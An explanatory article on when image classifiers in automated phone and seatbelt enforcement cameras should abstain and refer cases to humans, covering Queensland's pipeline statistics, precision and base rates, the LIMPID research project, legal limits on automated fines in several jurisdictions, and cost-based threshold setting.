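# When an image classifier should refer a case to a human: abstention in automated traffic fines and other penalties

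## How a camera image becomes a fine, and where the model can decline to decide

Automated traffic enforcement uses roadside cameras to record offences and penalise drivers without a police officer stopping the car. Older cameras measure something specific, such as a car's speed or its position when the light turned red. Since about 2020, several governments have added cameras that photograph the front seats and use image-recognition software to look for a phone in the driver's hand or an unworn seatbelt. The evidence for these offences is what the photo appears to show, and a photo taken through the windscreen of a fast-moving car can be hard to interpret.

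The software is a *classifier*, a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, here "offence" or "no offence". Typically, the model gives the image a *score* for how likely an offence is, and the system compares that score with a *threshold*, the value at which it switches from one action to another. With two classes and a single threshold, every image gets a verdict, even a blurred one. The alternative is *abstention*, in which the model gives no verdict. The operator can then pass the image to a human to decide (*referral*) or delete it and fine nobody (*discard*).

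The Australian state of Queensland has published enough about its cameras for an outsider to follow one photograph all the way through.

### From the roadside to the letterbox

Queensland's transport department switched on its phone and seatbelt cameras in July 2021, sent warning letters for the first three months and began fining drivers in November. Acusensus supplies the cameras, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Some cameras are fixed to existing road structures, and others are portable and placed at sites the department chooses using crash data.

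The Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment Report and Independent Review* (2022), written by the consultancy IIS Partners, gives the fullest account of the steps. A radar triggers the camera, which takes several pictures of every passing vehicle's number plate and front seats. The camera also records the place, the time, and the vehicle's speed and direction. Software inside the camera then examines the pictures, so that images of people doing nothing wrong need not leave it.

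If the software finds no possible offence, the system does not send the images on and generally deletes them within a short time. If it does find one, it crops the picture to the relevant part so that nobody can identify the vehicle, adds a block of data and sends the package over an encrypted link to the supplier. The Queensland Government (2021), in the regulation that approved the camera, defined the entry in that data block, "Mobile Phone" or "Seatbelt", as the offence "possibly detected by the system", so at this point the file records only a suspicion.

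An employee of the supplier, whom the department calls a "pre-adjudicator", then checks whether the crop is good enough to use and seems to show an offence. Images without an apparent offence go no further, and the employee's yes-or-no answers also help train the software. The Queensland Government's public web page *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras* omits this check and goes straight from the software to the revenue office. The omission is unfortunate because people look at by far the most images at this stage.

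Only after that, once the images have reached the government's own system, does a case-handling portal use the number plate in the original photograph to fetch details from the vehicle register, according to the flow chart in the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). Staff can also search the register by hand, for instance to trace a driver from another state. The register includes seatbelt exemptions, such as medical ones. A misread plate at this step sends the fine to the wrong household, however good the classifier is.

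Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office, which administers the state's fines, then review the case. One adjudicates and the other checks the decision. By law, an authorised officer must adjudicate before any notice goes out, and must reasonably believe that someone committed the offence. The human reviewers can also decline to find an offence. If there is any doubt, no notice goes out, according to CarExpert's *Queensland cameras record over 100000 mobile phone and seatbelt offences*.

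However, a case rejected at the revenue office differs from a discard in the sense given above because its images stay on file. In the 2024 assessment, IIS Partners found that the unit kept all images in its portal, including those in which reviewers had found no offence. Staff's reasons included investigating drivers who falsely name someone else as the person at the wheel. The consultancy advised deletion by default. The driver isn't fined in either case, but deletion at the camera spares them having a photograph kept on file.

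If both reviewers agree on an offence, a mailing house prints the notice and posts it, with the pictures, to the vehicle's registered operator. CarExpert reported that the seatbelt penalty had risen from 413 Australian dollars and three demerit points to 1,078 dollars and four points. The recipient can pay, nominate another driver by statutory declaration, report the car as sold or stolen, or point to an exemption. A driver can also view the image online in high resolution and email the revenue office to ask for a second look. The man featured in CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* had not known that this review existed and expected to have to go to court.

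The Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences* explains that the rules admitting camera images as evidence do not reverse the burden of proof. In court, the prosecution must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that the image shows a person not correctly wearing a seatbelt.

### What the Queensland figures for 2024 mean

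The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a count for each stage of this system, which ran on nine portable devices and twelve fixed lanes in 2024. The percentages in the last column are calculated from these counts.

| Stage | Cases in 2024 | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Software assesses an image | 208.4 million | |
| Supplier's staff check it | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
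| Revenue office reviews it | 137,000 | 5% |
| Revenue office issues a fine | 114,000 | 83% |

The software thus cleared 98.7% of its assessments with no human involved. The proportion of images that the model decides by itself is called *coverage*, and the error rate among those images is called *selective risk*. Researchers use both measures to judge a model that can abstain, because either one alone is easy to improve. A model can make few mistakes by deciding only the most obvious 1% of images, or reach perfect coverage by deciding all of them.

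Queensland's coverage is public, but its selective risk can't be calculated from the counts. When the software clears an image, the only mistake it can make is a *missed offence*, a real offence that the system discards. Suppose, for illustration, that it missed 114,000 offences in 2024, as many as ended in fines. The selective risk would be 114,000 divided by 205.7 million cleared assessments, or only about 0.06%, even though the software had missed half of the offences.

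The percentage is tiny because the *base rate*, the share of all photographed drivers who are committing the offence, is low. A low base rate also distorts most of the familiar measures, including accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. If every fine in 2024 was deserved and the software missed no offences, then counting each flag as a verdict of "offence" makes the software about 98.8% accurate. On the same assumptions, a camera that cleared every driver would be more than 99.9% accurate but would never catch anyone.

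Of the 2.7 million assessments that the software passed on, 114,000, or about 4%, ended in a fine. This percentage is a rough measure of *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real offences, rather than accuracy, so it does not mean that the software is wrong 96% of the time. Precision depends as much on the base rate and the threshold as on the quality of the model.

Suppose that out of a million drivers, one in a thousand is holding a phone. A classifier flags 95% of those thousand offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It is right about roughly 99% of the drivers, but it produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, a precision of just under 9%. If the operator raises the threshold so that the same classifier flags only 80% of offenders and one innocent driver in ten thousand, precision rises to 89%. The model itself has not improved, and it now misses 200 offenders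 instead of 50.

Queensland has chosen to stay near the low-precision end. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the supplier's high number of checks lets people examine more of the software's assessments while its accuracy is still improving. The 2.7 million is therefore partly a result of policy. A stricter threshold would have raised the 4% immediately, but it would also have missed more offences and left less material for correcting the model.

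The software can assess the same photograph twice, once for phones and once for seatbelts, so the 208.4 million assessments don't equal the number of photographs or drivers. If it had assessed every photograph twice, there would be 104.2 million photographs. The table therefore doesn't give the base rate, and the count of flags may also include some photographs twice.

A fine is also an imperfect sign of a real offence. Reviewers drop some true offences because the image leaves room for doubt or because the person has an exemption, which pushes the 4% below the true precision. But the 114,000 includes fines that the authorities later withdrew, and presumably some uncontested *wrongful fines*, meaning fines for people who did not commit the offence. The audit's counts are better evidence of how much work each stage does than of the programme's accuracy, although the audit presents them as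 accuracy statistics.

The supplier's staff rejected about 2.56 million flags, or 95% of those they reviewed. The revenue office then declined to fine in some 23,000 of the 137,000 cases that had passed both the software and a human reviewer, roughly one in six, so the last check is not a formality. There is little public evidence of how often it still lets a wrongful fine through. The transport department compares the software's results with human assessments every week, but the Queensland Audit Office published no error rate from those comparisons. The 2022 privacy assessment recommended a study of the final checkers' accuracy over time, which the department had not done by May 2024.

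In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), state MP Michael Berkman asked for the false positive and false negative rates from the system's accuracy tests, the share of fines that drivers contest, and the share they contest successfully. The transport minister provided none of these figures, but described the supplier's contract and referred Berkman to the Treasurer on enforcement procedures.

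### Three ways to divide the work

Queensland's arrangement is one of three basic designs, and they differ in which verdicts the machine may make final.

In a *clear-only* design, the machine may let drivers go, but humans decide every fine. The system discards images that score below a single threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Queensland uses this design, and the Australian state of Victoria appears to as well. *How the cameras work*, a page from Victoria's Transport Accident Commission (TAC), describes software that rejects or flags each image and an officer who verifies the flagged ones.

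A *clear-and-fine* design has two thresholds. With made-up values, the system might discard every case that scores below 0.05, issue a fine automatically for every case above 0.98, and abstain on the cases in between, referring them to a human.

The *fully automatic* design uses a single threshold to decide whether to issue a fine or discard the case. The model never abstains, so coverage is 100%.

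Queensland's software can be said to abstain on the images it flags, because the label it puts on them is not binding. For the driver, the model gives a final answer on 98.7% of assessments and none on the remaining 1.3%. The clear-only design does not distinguish between cases within that 1.3%. A human must decide before any fine, whether the image shows a phone pressed to the driver's ear or a dark smudge near the knee.

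The designs also differ in which mistakes the machine can cause alone. Under clear-only, it can cause only missed offences, because a wrongful fine needs human agreement, in Queensland from three people in succession. How much protection that gives depends on whether those people judge the picture afresh or go along with the flag. Under clear-and-fine, the machine can cause both kinds of mistake alone, so an operator needs to know the error rate among automatic fines separately from the error rate among automatic clearances. A single selective risk would combine the two, and there are so many more clearances that it would hide the error rate among fines.

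The usual argument for letting software issue fines is that it saves labour, but judging by Queensland's figures, the saving depends heavily on the stage of review. If the software had issued all 114,000 fines of 2024 by itself, without error, the supplier's queue would have shrunk by just 4%, because nearly everything in it was not an offence. The revenue office would have had 23,000 cases to review instead of 137,000. Reducing the supplier's workload requires a classifier that confidently clears more innocent drivers, and it can do that without the power to issue fines.

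An operator can also drop a case when the model abstains, instead of referring it to a human. For example, an operator with a clear-and-fine system and too few reviewers could discard all the doubtful cases. Drivers would then experience a fully automatic system that issues a fine above 0.98 and does nothing below it. If the system logs its abstentions, the operator can still report how many cases were dropped for doubt, and at which sites or in what weather, whereas a system with only two outcomes counts those drivers as cleared.

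### The traffic fine as a research problem: LIMPID

The French research project LIMPID took up the harder version of the problem, in which the machine's output leads to a penalty. It was a three-year project of Télécom Paris, an engineering school, and IDEMIA, an identity and security company, which coordinated it. It began in December 2020 with 562,689 euros from the French National Research Agency. *Leveraging Interpretable Machines for Performance Improvement and Decision*, Despiegel's grant summary that gave the project its name, describes only face recognition and the quality of face images. The project's website lists the traffic case as the first of two uses that the researchers meant to study.

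The site describes that case in general terms, as software that has to detect people whose behaviour breaks a rule and sort images into "infringement or not". LIMPID planned to do this with millions of labelled pictures and a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard type of image-recognition model. It listed difficulties that Queensland's figures illustrate. Few people commit the offence, and false alarms and misses have different impacts. Reflections, weather, awkward camera angles and objects of similar colour spoil many of the images. A positive match was also eventually meant to generate a legal document automatically, so the recipient had to be able to understand the reason for it.

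The LIMPID project therefore concluded that a trustworthy classifier should indicate whether its prediction is reliable and refer the case to a human when it is not, above all when the outcome is a traffic fine. A plain two-class model cannot do this. This requirement and the automatic legal document together make up the clear-and-fine design. The researchers named four kinds of image on which the model should abstain, ranging from very noisy images to ones unlike anything in the training data, and noted that each kind may need a different remedy.

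LIMPID traced the theory of abstention to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections, as abstentions were then called. The more cases a recogniser may reject, the fewer mistakes it makes on the rest, so the designer has to choose how many rejections to allow. The project warned that too strict an abstention rule does severe damage of its own. In a camera system, the referral queue would grow too long for anyone to work through, or the operator would drop real offences because it has too few reviewers.

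LIMPID's technical aim was to develop a general framework for training and testing classifiers that can abstain, including new methods for neural networks with theoretical guarantees and new performance measures relevant to the legal requirements. The researchers wanted to train the prediction and the decision to abstain together, with a penalty for each mistake and each abstention during training, rather than only use a finished model's confidence score. They distrusted relying on that score because earlier work had found that a higher score does not necessarily mean the network is more likely to be right.

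The explanations were meant for citizens, who need to understand and check decisions made against them; operators, who may need an explanation almost immediately to validate a case; and oversight bodies, which have to answer for the whole system. LIMPID also expected a government decree authorising such a system to face close scrutiny from higher legal authorities beforehand and challenges from individuals or civil liberties groups afterwards. The engineers therefore worked from a provisional list of legal and ethical requirements. They planned to revise it with legal specialists as the methods developed, then compare it with what the finished tools could do.

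## What the law lets a machine decide alone

Several legal systems require a human to take part in a decision that penalises someone. Referring only doubtful images to a reviewer doesn't satisfy this requirement, because the requirement applies to each fine separately. If a system clears images that score below 0.05, issues fines for those above 0.98 and refers the rest, a driver whose photograph scores 0.99 gets a fine that no human has considered. If the classifier improves and more images score above 0.98, more fines will go out without review.

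An operator that must have a human decide on every fine therefore has to use the clear-only design, and one that wants to fine automatically needs a law that permits it. In Europe the argument is mostly about data protection law, which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The Australian and American disputes are about the older question of who holds the power to fine and whether that person has really used it.

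### Automated decisions in EU law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them just as seriously. A fine has a legal effect because it creates a debt. The article's exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract and decisions made with the person's explicit consent don't fit traffic fines. A camera operator would need the exception for decisions authorised by EU or national law that also lays down suitable safeguards.

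Often, however, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. It covers bodies with law-enforcement powers when they process personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute criminal offences, or to carry out criminal penalties. "Criminal" has its own meaning in EU law, so a country can't avoid the Directive just by calling its traffic offences administrative.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, addressed this question in a 2021 case about Latvian penalty points, *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (C-439/19). It considered how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is and how severe the penalty can be. It treated the traffic offences behind the points as criminal, although Latvia classed them as administrative. The GDPR still governed the case, because the road safety agency was not acting as a law-enforcement authority in disclosing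 the points. So a police force that uses a phone camera to prosecute drivers will normally come under the Directive, while a road agency that reuses the same photographs to plan a safety campaign will come under the GDPR.

Article 11 of the Directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention from the authority. So neither law bans automatic fines outright. A parliament can authorise them if drivers can get a human to look at their case, even if only after the notice has arrived. The test does not depend on whether the model abstains on doubtful images, although a legislature could make referral of such images one of the safeguards.

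Letting the system clear drivers on its own raises far fewer legal problems, because the Directive restricts decisions with adverse effects and a driver whose photograph the system discards owes nothing. The operator still needs a legal basis for taking the photograph. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 2018 that automated number-plate checks interfere with the rights of every driver they scan, even when the system finds no match and deletes the data immediately.

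A human's presence does not always stop a decision from being "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, addressed this in its 2018 guidelines on automated decisions. It classed a speeding fine imposed purely on a speed camera's evidence as an automated decision, and warned organisations against inventing human involvement to get round Article 22. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be more than a token gesture, and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the result.

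### SCHUFA and the reviewer who follows the score

In December 2023 the Court of Justice went further, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which scores how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer loan almost every time the applicant's score was low.

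The court reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA, because it would have made no decision. The applicant also could not get an explanation of the score from the bank, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

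A camera programme divides the work similarly. The supplier's software produces a flag, and an official in another building acts on it. If officials almost always confirm what the software suggests, a driver could argue that the flag was the real decision. That argument might fail, because the court was interpreting the GDPR in a case about private lending, and applying the ruling to police under the Directive depends on the similar wording of the two articles.

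It would also be hard to apply to figures like Queensland's. People there rejected about 96% of the software's flags in 2024, so the flag clearly didn't settle the outcome. But with a stricter threshold for flagging, even a careful reviewer would confirm most flags. The court set no rate of agreement above which human review stops counting, and a high rate could mean either that the classifier is good or that the reviewer is lazy. Evidence of what reviewers do when the flag is wrong would be far more useful.

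### Is an offence detector "high-risk" under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules on human oversight and accuracy, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the supplier to build such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and requires the supplier to state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

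Article 14 does not require a human to approve every output, so a system that either clears or fines each case could comply if someone can intervene. Article 15 might do more to improve fines, since the authority buying the system would at least have written accuracy figures.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and its sixth point covers law enforcement. According to *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, this point does not cover systems that check for speeding, running a red light, riding without a helmet or using a smartphone at the wheel. These are not biometric systems under the first point either. The page also treats number-plate readers as technology for identifying vehicles rather than people.

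Adding face recognition to identify the driver would make the system high-risk, because this is remote biometric identification. Article 14 normally requires two competent people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it.

That leaves the second point of Annex III, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says covers AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical infrastructure, including road traffic. The Service Desk's entry on traffic cameras doesn't address this point. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the definition of a safety component now includes a component whose intended purpose is "to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety". A supplier that advertises its phone-detection cameras as life-saving comes close to describing them as safety components.

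The better argument is probably that the cameras are not safety components. They produce evidence and do not control traffic, and if one breaks down, the only safety lost is its deterrent effect. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) similarly say that patrol robots in heating plants lack a safety function because they can detect a problem but can't act on it. They treat software that picks out power-grid anomalies for a human operator to check the same way. But the draft counts a water-pressure sensor as a safety component, although it only measures. It also includes cameras that directly protect the perimeter of an electricity site, so a system that only detects things is not automatically excluded.

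The guidelines aren't binding, but regulators will start from them. The compliance company Secure Privacy says a supplier that departs from them needs to document its reasons. It also reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft as classifying systems by their intended purpose, whether or not a human is involved, so adding a human reviewer won't move a system out of the high-risk class.

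Even a high-risk camera system would not have to meet Articles 14 and 15 yet. The "digital omnibus", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were behind schedule. It came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and postponed the date for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

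The omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety function. It excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or automation, and it makes the purpose set by the supplier decisive. That probably helps a supplier who describes a product as a tool for processing evidence. The police must still comply with the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, because the AI Act leaves both in force. In December 2026, those are the two EU laws that determine whether a camera system may issue fines without human involvement.

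### France: the weight of a machine's record

French law has long given automatic cameras special status as evidence. Under article L. 130-9 of the highway code, what an approved device records about offences such as speeding or running a red light counts as proof until someone shows otherwise. Article R. 130-11 extends this to findings made "by or from" approved devices about other offences, including phone use and missing seatbelts. The word "from" covers an officer who spots a phone in a picture taken by the device, so the finding need not be the device's own.

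This rule concerns proof and does not give the camera power to issue a fine. Officers at a national centre in Rennes validate the recordings before notices go out. The rule makes their decision matter more because a driver who receives a notice has to disprove it, which raises a separate question about the presumption of innocence. Approval is easier to justify for a device that measures speed than for a classifier that interprets a dark shape in someone's hand, because a laboratory can test a speed reading against a known value.

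France's data protection act of 1978 bars police from basing decisions solely on automated processing meant to predict or evaluate aspects of someone's personality or life. A phone detector arguably does neither, since it only identifies what the driver was doing at one moment. But Article 11 of the Directive is broader and covers any solely automated decision with an adverse legal effect, so a government would be taking a risk if it relied on the narrower French wording.

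The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, also ruled in June 2018 that an administration may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and validation (decision 2018-765 DC). The ruling concerned administrative decisions, not criminal fines, but it is relevant to any classifier that keeps learning from new images. An operator would have a stronger legal position if it froze the model, tested each new version and approved it before use.

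### The United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept the EU rules after Brexit and has since loosened them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which had banned solely automated decisions with some exceptions, and made parallel changes to the rules for police. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation may take such decisions about people as long as it tells them, lets them comment, and lets them contest the result and get a human to intervene.

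The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health. It could apply to seatbelt cameras, because some people are medically exempt from wearing a belt, and a system that checked for exemptions before fining would be using health data. Cameras that detect phone use would usually avoid this problem.

The Act does not specify what makes human involvement meaningful. Anyone applying the test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, and a minister can make regulations on which situations count. Review should pass the test if the reviewer opens the image, forms a view and can drop the case, but almost certainly should not if the reviewer approves two hundred cases with a single click. Most camera review falls somewhere between these two, with a person looking at a picture for a few seconds after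 software has indicated what to look for.

Traffic law may restrict automatic fines more than data protection law does. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988 lets the police offer a driver a fixed penalty by post when a constable "has reason to believe" that the driver committed an offence. The 2025 Act did not make a classifier count as a constable. Even if data protection law allows a fully automatic fine, issuing one would require a change to the traffic statute or a way to attribute the belief to an officer.

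### Australia: who holds the power to decide

Australian courts and watchdogs have mainly asked whether the law gives a machine the power to decide. Queensland, for example, requires an officer to hold a reasonable belief, which software can't do on the officer's behalf.

The leading case on machine decisions is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt for a lump sum, but the tax office later said it had never decided to waive the interest. Two of the three federal judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it, and that nobody had reached the conclusion the letter expressed. The third judge dissented, arguing that the law should adapt to how government now works. The majority's view helped the government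 in that case, but a driver could use the same reasoning to argue that a fine nobody thought about is not a decision.

Parliament can authorise automated decisions by statute. Australia's federal social security law, for example, treats a computer program's decision as that of the responsible official. But the same field also produced Robodebt, the country's best-known failure of automated government. Under this scheme, the federal government averaged a welfare recipient's annual income over the year's fortnights and demanded repayment where the average exceeded what the person had reported. The entitlement depended on actual earnings in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared, that a debt calculated this way had no valid basis.

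Paul Miller, the Ombudsman of New South Wales, investigates complaints about the state's public bodies. In *Avoiding (and investigating) automated maladministration* (2023), he argues that Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the sums by hand. The legislation gave no power to create a debt by averaging, so neither better software nor a human check at the end could have made it lawful. An agency would make the equivalent mistake with a camera if it trained a classifier on something close to the offence, such as a hand near the ear, and treated a confident score as proof that the driver was holding a phone.

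Miller's own office dealt with a case closer to traffic fines. Revenue NSW, which collects the state's unpaid fines, can order a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. The law gave officials some discretion over whether to issue these orders, but the agency's computer was issuing them automatically. After the Ombudsman raised concerns, Revenue NSW had a person press "go" at the end of each day to release them. The Ombudsman then obtained a senior barrister's opinion that the process had been unlawful both before and after this change. In the barrister's view, an official had to actively consider whether to issue each order, so adopting the computer's list in bulk was not enough.

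This was a legal opinion, not a court ruling, but it is the clearest answer available to the idea that any click by a human makes an automatic system lawful. It also applies fairly well to fines, because New South Wales officers have discretion to give a caution instead of a penalty notice. An operator who collected all cases above 0.98 and had an officer release them together each evening would face the same objection. Referring the cases below 0.98 for careful review wouldn't resolve it, because the objection is about the cases the officer never considered.

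The Ombudsman also counts a system as automated decision-making when a human makes the final decision. Miller's example is the state's phone-detection cameras. As his office understood the system in 2023, a human reviewed every image that the software selected and decided whether to issue a fine. He includes the software because filtering images contributes to the decision. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024), a survey that his office funded, uses a similarly broad definition that includes preliminary assessments and recommendations. It found that humans were mostly still involved but that further automation was "a short step away".

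Under the broad definition, an agency is responsible for how its software filters cases as well as for what its officers do afterwards, because the software determines which drivers an officer will ever suspect. The definition doesn't make such filtering unlawful.

Miller compares this with drug detection dogs, which he half-seriously calls "non-human intelligence tools". New South Wales police had used them for years before a magistrate held in 2001 that a search with a dog was illegal, because the power to stop and search people did not cover it. Parliament then passed a law authorising their use. Police policy treated a dog's signal as reasonable suspicion to search someone, although only 26% of the people searched after a signal had drugs on them. Whether or not that rate justifies a search, it would be alarmingly low for a penalty, which is why the officer's own judgement after the flag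 matters so much in law.

### Florida: how far a vendor may sort

The most detailed legal argument about what may happen to an image before an officer sees it comes from American red-light camera cases. Florida law lets only a traffic enforcement officer issue the citation, but it allows a city's agent to "review" the images first. In these cases, a company's employees did most of the sorting, and the disputes were about outsourcing, not AI. But a classifier that removes images before the officer sees them has the same power over the outcome as an employee who does so.

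In *City of Hollywood v. Arem*, the city had hired American Traffic Solutions to run its cameras. The company reviewed the images and sent an officer only the cases it considered violations. The officer clicked "Accept", and the company printed and posted the notice, according to Midpage's *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014). Florida's Fourth District appeal court ruled for the city but reversed itself on rehearing, according to Rumberger's *New Red Light Camera Case Stops More than Just Traffic*. It held that the city could not delegate this screening to a private company and that the citation had to be dismissed. Local 10 News' *Ruling puts brakes on red-light cameras in most Fla. cities* (2014) quoted a lawyer who advised drivers with such tickets to go to court instead of paying.

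The court objected that the company could drop a case for reasons of its own, which gave it unsupervised power to clear drivers. In the court's view, the company also had in effect the power to fine them, because the officer "merely acquiesces" in what the company had decided.

Luis Torres Jimenez made the same argument against the city of Aventura, which used the same company. He didn't dispute that he had turned right on red where a sign forbade it. A county judge dismissed his ticket because of *Arem*. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016), largely because Aventura had organised the sorting differently.

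Under its contract with Aventura, the company was to hold back only images that "clearly fail to establish" an offence. The city had also written guidelines for the sorting. For instance, the company offered four ways to define the edge of the junction, and the city chose the painted stop line. The reviewer then had to check only whether the front tyres were behind that line when the light was red. The court regarded this as clerical work because the answer is nearly always a plain yes or no.

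Under a separate city rule, close calls always went to the police. These were images in which the tyres were touching the line, or a strobe or an old-style bulb made the light's colour hard to read, and any situation the guidelines didn't mention. The company trained its staff with the rhyme "when in doubt, send it out". In a typical month about 5,000 images went to the police and 3,000 did not. Officers approved between 65% and 70% of those they reviewed, or about 3,250 to 3,500 citations a month, and the court took this rate as evidence that they were not simply approving whatever they were sent.

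This is effectively an abstention rule, but it differs from the one in a clear-and-fine system. In Aventura, the company could act alone only when it was sure that an image did not show an offence. It had to refer every other case to a human, even when it was certain that the driver was guilty. The images it discarded stayed on file with a reason attached, and a police sergeant looked through the reasons from time to time. That check is worth copying, because a wrongly discarded image normally leaves no record for anyone to find.

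The Florida Supreme Court upheld the result in 2018 and disapproved *Arem* to the extent that it conflicted with the court's ruling. The court read the statute as allowing a city's agent to review images for any purpose except deciding whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe an offence took place. The agent may sort images under the city's written guidelines, but a trained officer must decide whether to issue each citation.

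The rule for close calls, "when in doubt, send it out", mattered less in the Florida Supreme Court's ruling than in the appeal court's. The appeal court had listed it among the reasons Aventura's system was lawful. The Supreme Court mentioned it when describing that earlier ruling, but its own holding requires only written guidelines and an officer's decision. Three of the seven justices would have required even less. Their separate opinion in *Luis Torres Jimenez v. State of Florida* found nothing in the statute to stop a city from using a company to help screen images. The rule remains good practice in Florida, but a city that dropped it would not clearly be breaking the law.

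Jimenez had also complained that sorting let other offenders escape. The court replied that a police officer who stops one speeding driver also lets others go by, and that nobody had alleged discrimination. A fined driver therefore cannot use other drivers' missed offences as a defence. This makes legal sense, but it leaves the people who bring cases to court with little reason to expose a filter that misses too many offences.

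It is less clear how the Florida rulings would apply to a classifier that looks for phones. The appeal court relied on how simple it is to see whether a traffic light is red, but deciding whether a grey rectangle on someone's lap is a phone takes judgement. A city could write "forward everything that scores above 0.2" into its guidelines, but no official could tell from reading that rule which pictures it covers. The Supreme Court's broader reading of "review" would probably allow such a filter, but it would not allow the software to issue the citation, however high the score. The appeal court did accept that, after the officer has clicked, a computer could print and post the notice and send a copy to the court.

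### The rules compared

None of these laws requires a model to abstain. They regulate what happens when the model classifies an image with high confidence, and they restrict findings of "offence" much more than findings of "no offence". The table covers phone and seatbelt cameras, except in Florida, where the rulings concern red-light cameras.

| Jurisdiction | May the machine clear drivers? | May it fine alone? | What must the human do? |
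|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if the photography itself has a legal basis | Only if a law authorises it and provides safeguards | Intervene at the driver's request if fines are automatic; otherwise take a real part in the decision, with power to change it |
| France | Yes, on the same condition | Not under current practice; a decree would face the EU limits as well | Validate the recording, which then counts as proof until the driver disproves it |
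| United Kingdom | Yes | Data protection law allows it with safeguards, but traffic law relies on a constable's belief | Have reason to believe there was an offence, and be meaningfully involved unless the safeguards for automated decisions apply |
| Australia | Yes, but the NSW Ombudsman counts the filter as part of the decision | Not in Queensland; elsewhere it depends on who holds the power under the statute | In Queensland, reasonably believe there was an offence; where the law gives a discretion, consider each case |
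| Florida | A vendor may sort under the city's written guidelines; the courts have not ruled on a classifier | No | Decide on probable cause for each citation |

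## How sure to be before fining someone

If the law lets a machine issue fines, the operator still has to decide how high the score must be. The thresholds of 0.05 and 0.98 in the earlier examples were arbitrary. A better method is to assign a numerical loss to each kind of mistake and to each review, then choose the action with the lowest average loss. The calculation is short, but justifying the numbers is much harder, and some objections to automatic fines have nothing to do with how bad the mistakes are.

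### Costs and thresholds

Let p be the probability that an image shows a real offence. In practice p is an estimate and reviewers make mistakes, but assume for now that the operator knows p exactly and that the reviewer is always right. A wrongful fine costs F, a missed offence costs M and a review costs R. Correct decisions cost nothing. The system can do one of three things with an image:

- An automatic fine is a mistake if the driver is innocent, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
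- A discard is a mistake if the driver is guilty, so its expected cost is p × M.
- A referral costs R either way.

Discarding a case has a lower expected loss than referring it when p × M is less than R, which means p is below R/M. Fining has a lower expected loss than referring when (1 − p) × F is less than R, which means p is above 1 − R/F. Referring has the lowest expected loss when p is between these two thresholds.

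Suppose a wrongful fine costs 400, a missed offence 40 and a review 2, in dollars or any other unit. The operator should then discard images whose probability of showing an offence is below 2/40, or 0.05, fine automatically when it is above 1 − 2/400, or 0.995, and send the rest to a reviewer.

The upper threshold is high because a wrongful fine costs much more than a review. If a thousand images each have a 0.99 chance of showing an offence, fining all the drivers automatically produces about ten wrongful fines, at a cost of 4,000, while reviewing all the images costs 2,000. If the chance is 0.999, there is about one wrongful fine, at a cost of 400, so reviewing the images costs more than it saves.

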